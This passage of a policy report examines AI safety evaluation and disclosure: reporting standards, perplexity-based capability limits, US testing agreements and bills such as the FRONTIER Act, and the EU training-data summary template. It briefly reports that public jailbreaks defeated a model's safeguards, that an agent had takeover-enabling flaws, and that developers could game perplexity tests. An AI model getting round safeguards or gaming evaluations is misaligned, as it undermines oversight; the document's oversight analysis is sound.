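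The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers whose members scored highest on the White House promises, has published guidance on designing such tests. One method it describes is a threat simulation, in which novices work through a core sequence of steps in a simulated biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers measure how much access raises the success rate. This tests whether a model would help an attacker more directly than a written exam does, but it is slow and needs many participants. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the rate rises from 10% to 25%, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

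There is little evidence that developers have adopted these methods. OpenAI told the OECD that it contributes to standards efforts including MLCommons safety evaluations and the Forum's work on frontier risk, but contributing to a standard is a weaker commitment than reporting results under it. The only STREAM scores described so far are the poor ones that Reed and colleagues gave to three reports that predate it.

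The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, published about a year after STREAM, offer a partial test of its effect. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled refusals, attempts and baselines differently, but they disclosed enough for a reader to work out why their numbers differ, which is STREAM's main purpose. It's unclear whether STREAM influenced these disclosures.

### Results with and without safeguards

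*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that policymakers need a model's scores both with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them, or who stole the model and removed them, while the score with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from it. Leaving out either score can badly mislead readers.

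Suppose model A scores 70% on a test of dangerous capabilities without safeguards and 5% with them, while model B scores 20% and 5%. If developers publish only the scores with safeguards, the models look equally safe, although A's safety depends almost entirely on its safeguards. That would be a serious concern if the developer planned to release A's weights publicly, because users could then remove the safeguards. If developers publish only the scores without safeguards, A looks as dangerous as an unprotected model with the same abilities, and its developer gets no credit for building good safeguards.

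One reasonable objection to publishing everything is that a detailed account of what an unprotected model can do might show attackers which model is worth stealing. The paper's recommendation largely avoids this problem, because it would require companies to disclose capabilities with and without safeguards to approved government bodies, and would set only minimum requirements for what they tell the public. The paper also rightly calls for standardised evaluation methods. "With safeguards" could mean the model's own trained refusals, or those plus filters and account monitoring, and two companies that defined it differently would again publish numbers that can't be compared.

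### A single number for capability

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a much simpler common measure, perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants rival companies to agree on limits, measured by perplexity, to how capable their models may become. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then proposed that companies put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

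Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, or token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. OpenAI measured the losses on internal code that it had kept out of training.

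The method appeals partly because it produces one number, which a company can compute without deciding what counts as a refusal or which experts to hire. Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and that companies can game them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026).

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, 12 days after Pachocki's essay, and published Anthropic's own figures. No regulator had asked for them, which shows that voluntary disclosure can be quick when a rival goes first. But Anthropic measured its models on its own code, which may be harder or easier to predict than the other company's, so readers can't compare the two curves directly. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which would distort the comparison even if they used the same code.

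Kaplan's other objections would remain even if everyone measured perplexity on the same text. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, so a limit on perplexity would have applied to both equally. Kaplan warns that such a limit would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather track several measures.

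The example of GPT-4o and o1 is persuasive, but it depends on an index that outsiders cannot reproduce. Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by the research organisation Epoch AI and added many benchmarks, mostly internal ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*.

Kaplan also says companies could game perplexity. A company advertising its model wants a low perplexity, but one close to an agreed ceiling would want a high perplexity and could get it by choosing messier code for the test. This would be harder if an outsider held the test text and kept it secret. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post raises the idea of embedding evaluators in the companies.

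### Would a law freeze immature methods?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained that companies' safety documents were full of phrases like "we may decide", and she suggested backing the commitments with legislation. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) also quotes Sara Hooker of the developer Cohere, who liked the OECD's standard questions but questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term.

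The main argument against legislating on evaluations is that the methods are too new. A legislature that picks a test today may still require it years after it stops being useful.

The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, supports this. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly. Companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. If a law passed in 2021 had made MMLU the official measure of capability, developers would now be filing nearly identical scores that were of no use to regulators.

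Even specialists in standards are unsure what to make compulsory. NIST, the US government's standards agency, asks reviewers of its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or merely suggested, and how to fit testing into them.

But this argument applies only to laws that prescribe a particular test. A law could instead require a developer to name the version it tested, say whether safeguards were active, give the number of attempts and describe the human baseline. Those requirements would have worked for MMLU in 2021 and would work for ExploitBench now. The EU's model documentation form, which a later section covers, also lists information to record and leaves the choice of benchmark open.

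Disclosing methods also has limits. A reader who knows how OpenAI and Anthropic each counted attempts on ExploitBench can understand why their scores differ, but can't convert one score into the other. For that, the law would have to require developers to report the result of each attempt, so that anyone could calculate both scores. A developer could also choose an easy test and describe its method fully. And if the disclosure requirement were as loosely worded as the first OECD questionnaire, companies could meet it by providing a link.

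Disclosure rules also become outdated, though more slowly than tests. The OECD added questions on agents about 15 months after the first version of its questionnaire opened, without needing legislation. A law could get some of that flexibility by setting the duty to disclose and letting an agency update the list of items.

Leaving formats to industry also creates a problem of incentives. Participants in the first OECD round strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter others from joining. They may be right, but Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Better evaluation science would not remove that motive, and companies with larger gaps would have less reason to agree to a stricter format.

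## US federal testing and reporting: a duty withdrawn in 2025, voluntary agreements, and bills to compel testing

No law required the promises, questionnaires and methods described so far. From early 2024, however, the US federal government required developers of the largest models to hand over safety test results. In January 2025 a new president revoked the order behind that requirement. Developers' behavior after that is some evidence of whether the requirement had mattered, although the government kept the reports confidential.

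### The duty under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies about what industry can supply for national defence. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had not written the Act to supervise AI.

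The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, this meant models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

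These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, this meant tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, only to report the results of any they had run.

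In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. It would have covered any company that planned to cross the threshold in the next six months, and Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Little public information shows whether developers complied. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel developers to report, and Commerce later mentioned a pilot survey. Neither named the companies that answered, and information collected under the Act is generally confidential. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was the first released model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it came out four weeks after the revocation. If so, the government may never have received test results for a finished model that the duty covered.

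Grok 3 also scored zero on Wan and colleagues' risk questions. If the order had survived, xAI would have had to send the government whatever red-team results it had. The public would still not have seen those results, but officials could have asked xAI why there were so few.

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, while the order was still in force, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements went further than the order in one respect, because government staff could run their own tests instead of reading the company's results. The Trump administration kept the institute and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement.

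The US institute announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may veto a finding. The US and UK institutes have published criticism, as in their joint report of November 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, issued four weeks after the model's release. The American testers found that most of the publicly available jailbreaks they tried (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) defeated the built-in safeguards. But readers often learn about government tests only from the developer's own system card, where the developer decides how much to include.

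The sharing continued after the revocation. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported in September 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still giving models to American and British testers, although no rule required it. That month OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, so voluntary testing changed its conduct.

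The arrangements grew in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the think tank CSIS, this led the White House to consider government review of such models before release. In June it issued Executive Order 14409, which made participation voluntary. Companies may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That brought the number of companies CSIS names to five, and they do not include Meta or Amazon.

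### Why companies kept cooperating

The law may have been unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models through 2025, when the administration opposed regulation and Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. If they had shared models only because they feared new federal rules, they would have had reason to stop that year. They also had practical reasons to continue, because government testers find flaws at no charge, and some have classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that a company can't easily get elsewhere.

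Hersey offers a less generous reading, that companies were trying to avoid strict American and British rules. The timing of the newer agreements fits this, since three companies signed with CAISI while the White House was considering whether to regulate. But Mythos had also just given everyone a good reason to want more testing, which could also explain the timing. Legal requirements remained a prospect throughout, as California and the EU were adopting their own rules in 2025, and King & Spalding think the executive branch may yet impose some form of review before launch.

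The government had other ways to apply pressure. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security. A company that has seen the government restrict a rival's model may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

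The clearest loss from the revocation was a reporting duty that applied to every developer above the threshold. An agreement binds only a company that chooses to sign it. The revocation did not visibly change federal testers' access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already signed agreements. xAI did not sign with CAISI until 2026, so for more than a year after the revocation it had neither a federal reporting duty nor an agreement with the federal testers.

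### Four proposals to compel testing

Several current proposals would go beyond the 2023 order by requiring tests as well as reports.

| Proposal | Who would test | Standard | Who could block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | Referred to House committees in July |
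| Schatz–Warner bill | Federal government | None reported | No such power reported | Sponsors tried to force a Senate vote |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, with no licence needed | None reported for evaluations | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk | Circulated in Congress; Anthropic is rewriting part of it |
| Massachusetts, Section 164 | Outside evaluators hired by the developer | Evaluator's own judgement, with no pass mark | Nobody | Passed the state Senate; House has not agreed |

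The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two committees on 23 July. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and adds duties as companies get bigger:

- Any developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model, including the results of its risk assessments, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
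- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough.

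A developer could pass the yearly audit but fail the verifier's assessment. It can pass the audit by fully following its own framework, even if the framework is vague. The verifier has to judge whether following the framework keeps risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

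This standard is hard to apply. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and fears one kind of disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure the difference between those two probabilities, and many people would object to a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster whatever the benefits.

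If a verifier finds a problem, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must publish the report, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use through an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Most violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

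Less is public about the bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reports that it would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the federal government before release. They and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on it in the autumn. A duty to share a model is weaker than a duty to get permission to release it. For example, Warner's earlier Secure AI Act would guarantee the government access to frontier models, but companies could still release a model without approval and ignore any fixes the testers suggested, according to King & Spalding.

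Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would make the government convince a court before stopping a model. The court requirement would guard against arbitrary orders like those the senators complained about, but it would delay action in an emergency. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to change.

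None of these bills is close to becoming federal law. Senate negotiators have also been working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation when technology executives visited the White House on 29 September.

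### The Massachusetts evaluations

Massachusetts may act first. Its Senate put AI provisions into a large economic development bill, and an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the testing requirement. Large developers would have to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. At least once every 120 days, an outside evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk, examine how well the models can automate AI research, and say whether it disagreed with anything in the risk report.

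The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could ask the company questions. The evaluator would then publish its own report, with limited redactions. No company promises this in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed.

The state couldn't use the findings to halt a model. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that OpenAI still opposes the plan, warning that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, likened the yearly audits that Illinois requires to a car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. His comparison is fair about the effort involved, but the argument about delay is weaker because the amendment schedules evaluations without making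 companies wait for one before releasing a model.

Anthropic supports the proposal, which puts it at odds with other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic told Ryan's readers, in effect, that it wants stricter state laws while there is no federal standard. That position is consistent with circulating a federal draft that overrides some state laws, but it means Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal might not outlast a federal bill.

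Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version has no AI provisions and that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. The bill will lapse at the end of the session unless the negotiators agree on a text and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027.

### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

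In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. They called for mandatory independent audits against government standards. The record of the CAISI agreements partly supports their argument. A company can decline to sign, and the public doesn't know what the agreements let CAISI publish, but testers have found real flaws.

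The FRONTIER Act's supporters favour independent evaluation but don't want legislators to choose the tests. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, the group that devised the idea, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods. The law would then not require a test that soon stops being useful, as MMLU did. But two verifiers could judge similar models by different tests, leaving readers no better able to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's than they are now. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem, because the bill lets it set minimum requirements for assessments and formats for reports.

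A more immediate difficulty is finding enough evaluators. If Massachusetts covered eight developers, they would need about 24 evaluations and eight audits a year, and each set of evaluations would have to cover every type of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors exists yet, and expects building them to take years. Its main concern is that a federal law could cancel state laws before the evaluators are ready, leaving a period with neither state laws nor evaluators. The concern is practical, since an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

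The two main proposals handle the shortage differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would not have to hire a verifier until at least one year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. This would spare companies a requirement they couldn't meet, but the duty would never begin if Commerce licensed nobody. Under the Massachusetts proposal, evaluations could start on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to write standards for evaluators' qualifications. The first evaluators could therefore start work before those standards existed.

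Independence may be harder to secure than capacity, because under both proposals the developer chooses its evaluator and normally pays it. The Massachusetts proposal would ban financial dependence on the developer and payment that depends on the result. But an evaluator with three clients would still have a reason not to upset any of them, even with a fixed fee per report. The amendment allows government or pooled funding, which would weaken that incentive, but does not guarantee any funding.

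The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before a failure exposed it, and developers would have a reason to hire it in the meantime. The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it also gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

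## The EU's compulsory template for describing training data

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each new model, using an official template. Anyone can read these summaries, whereas the US government kept the reports it collected confidential, so outsiders could not check them. The EU template covers training data, not safety tests, but every developer answers the same questions, so outsiders can check the answers field by field.

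### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, including an open-source one, on the EU market. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into their products. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights. For example, a photographer may want to know whether a company trained on her pictures, or a user may want to know whether it trained on his messages.

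The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August. Since then, providers have had to publish the summary by the day a new model goes on the market, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models released before then. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring it in the first year. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

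The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains these main fields:

- **Size.** The provider ticks one of three bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.
- **Cut-off date.** It gives the month and year in which it last collected data.
- **Public datasets.** It names each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type, and describes the rest.
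- **Licensed data.** It says whether it has licensing deals with rights holders and for which types of data. It doesn't have to name the other party.
- **Other private data.** It names the main datasets only if their use is already public.
- **Scraped data.** It names its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), describes how they behave and when they ran, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped.
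- **User and synthetic data.** It says whether it trained on data from its users, and which AI models generated training material.
- **Legal safeguards.** It describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The list of domains is the most demanding item. A large company that scraped two million domains would have to name 200,000 of them. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a small company that scraped the same sites would name 1,000. The Commission encourages providers to answer questions about unlisted sites, but doesn't require them to. Domains are ranked by "size", but *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that this could mean file size, number of tokens or something else.

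### What developers disclosed before

Developers were becoming less open about their training data before the EU required them to describe it. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, according to *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets".

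At first the duty changed little. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect and described the training data in one sentence, which listed public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes this sentence along with similar passages from Google and Mistral. Google's passage on Gemini 3 Pro listed public datasets, crawled data, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. These categories are close to the template's headings, but Google gave no details about them.

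These passages are a reasonable guide to what developers would have gone on publishing without the law.

### How researchers found and graded the summaries

In January 2026, researchers from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and from Mozilla, which funded the work, searched for completed templates (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked developers' model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no completed templates from any of them.

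The researchers used an index of open-source models to find more summaries and ended up with four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also graded a document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. The document resembled the template but didn't mention the law.

The researchers grade each summary on up to 242 checks. An answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. They multiply each result by a weight from 1 to 25, add up the points and divide by the maximum possible, leaving out fields that don't apply. For example, a summary with only two checks, weighted 25 and 1, would score 1 out of 26, or about 4%, if it passed only the second.

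Each summary gets one score for transparency (whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on them). According to AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, a C+ (60% or more) means "somewhat transparent and useful", and a C means the summary falls short of that.

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest in January, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had replied to a question about whether it trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

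The researchers kept searching, and their later totals are much higher. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the totals as of 7 August, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives an undated count that includes models from September.

| Count | Summaries found | Models that seemed to need one but had none | Share found |
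|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| September 2026 or later | 80 | 46 | 63% |

At the last count, the researchers had graded 64 of the 80. Ten got at least a B+ on both measures. Those ten came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, none of which is a frontier developer. Forty-four of the 64, or 69%, got a C or worse for usefulness.

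| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+, one D | C to F | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
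| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

The last column is provisional. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers acknowledge that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI built it on Luna. They also found no summary from IBM, which earned the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can evidently be open about its models and still not publish the required document, or publish it where researchers can't find it.

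The grades also have weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights themselves and generally assume that an answer is true unless the summary contradicts itself. Developers with simple data can also get high grades more easily. Bria AI trained only on licensed material, for which the template requires little disclosure. A frontier developer that scraped much of the web has far more to explain, so the gap between Bria AI's and OpenAI's grades partly reflects what they trained on.

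### One template, many places

An independent dataset confirms that the summaries are scattered. Maynard collected summaries for 11 models from seven providers in mid-2026 for *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Google published a PDF report, Meta and OpenAI published PDF forms, and Microsoft put a text file beside its model. Hugging Face used an interactive web page, and Maynard had to extract the answers from its source code.

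There is no central register of summaries, so finding out which providers have published one takes research. The Commission requires providers to post the summary prominently on their websites and wherever they distribute the model, but in August AI Accountability Lab reported finding Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries almost by accident. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend an official portal with an online form, which would also stop providers from changing the questions.

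Maynard's dataset shows which standard answers are worth comparing. The size of the text data is nearly useless for comparing frontier models, because the top band includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but also SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. The middle band is no more precise, since its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. The answers on user data are more informative, with OpenAI and Meta ticking "yes" and Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and the Swiss AI Initiative ticking "no". Nobody outside the developers has audited any of these answers.

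### Working through OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. A newspaper publisher checking whether OpenAI had trained on its articles would learn the following from it.

| Field | OpenAI's answer | What the publisher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Nothing about its own articles |
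| Cut-off date | "Some data" collected no later than 6 August 2026 | Roughly how recent the data is |
| Public datasets | Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Its articles may be there, but OpenAI doesn't give the version, so it can't check |
| Licensed data | Neither "yes" nor "no", but a third box marked "Other" | Not whether other publishers have sold training rights |
| Crawler | GPTBot, with data from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Which crawler to look for in its server logs |
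| Main domains scraped | Categories, such as government resources and "region-specific portals" | Not whether its site is on the list |
| Opt-outs | OpenAI designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what to leave alone | How to refuse further crawling |

The crawler's name is the most useful answer because the publisher can use it to block GPTBot today, but the publisher still can't tell whether OpenAI already has its archive. The dates begin almost three years before OpenAI was founded, although the field is for data that the provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. OpenAI may have obtained an older collection, but it doesn't explain the dates.

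The list of public datasets looks incomplete too. OpenAI reported using public text, image, audio and video datasets, but named only Common Crawl's text. The template requires developers to name any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If no image dataset passed that threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34, because 33 datasets at 3% each add up to only 99%. The same is true of audio and video. It is possible that all three types were split among so many datasets, but it would be surprising.

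The summary would also confuse a ChatGPT user. OpenAI answered "no" to training on interactions with the model and "yes" to training on data from its other products, but the examples it gave of those products were ChatGPT and Codex, which people use to interact with OpenAI's models. The links to privacy settings are still helpful.

Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A summary can score well for transparency despite inadequate disclosure. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the same researchers' assessment of an earlier OpenAI summary, gave the section on scraped data 73% for transparency although OpenAI hadn't properly listed the domains. The section's usefulness score of 24% better reflects what a publisher could do with it.

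On 7 August the researchers reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary didn't show whether Reddit was among its sources.

OpenAI disclosed more on the EU template than it did under a looser Californian law. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of training data that covers twelve topics, but it provides no official form. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure as a list of broad sources, such as public websites, licensed datasets and user data. On the EU template, OpenAI also named a crawler, gave the dates of its crawled data and identified three of its own models that had generated training material. OpenAI's general attitude to openness can't easily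 explain the difference, since the same company wrote both documents.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Competition is one of developers' two main reasons to be vague. xAI challenged California's data law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. The trade-secret argument is strongest for synthetic data, which the Brussels think tank Bruegel says has become an important factor in developers' competitiveness. A rival might learn a lot from an exact description of how the data was made.

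The template lets providers keep secret the proportions of their data, their licensing partners and their unpublished private datasets. The Commission considered trade secrets when it wrote the template and still required the list of domains. Open Future argues that these lists would reveal little to competitors, because all the major developers scrape roughly the same public web. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until at least two developers publish their lists.

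The other reason is that copyright lawsuits give developers an incentive to hide what they trained on, as Orr notes. A publisher that found its site on a list could use the list as evidence. This explains why a company would leave the field vague, but it's a poor reason to allow it, because the law's stated purpose is to help rights holders enforce their rights. A company may still decide that risking a fine would cost less than facing a strong copyright claim.

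Some people who want accountability doubt that longer lists would deliver it. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why a developer chose it or how anyone could contest the choice. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also questions the template's practical value to rights holders, particularly for licensing, since providers don't have to identify individual works. Both points are fair. But unlike the phrase "region-specific portals", a domain name would give a publisher a reason to ask whether OpenAI had trained on a particular article, even though it wouldn't prove that it had.

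### What changed around the enforcement date

More developers published summaries as enforcement approached. In January 2026, none of the six large developers that Blankvoort and colleagues checked first had published one. By mid-2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI had done so, according to Maynard. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had also published summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began.

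Mistral and xAI are the strongest evidence that the law changes what developers do. Neither met its Seoul commitment on time or answered the OECD's questionnaire, but both filled in the EU template. DeepSeek, which took part in neither voluntary scheme, has also published a training-data summary, although a poor one.

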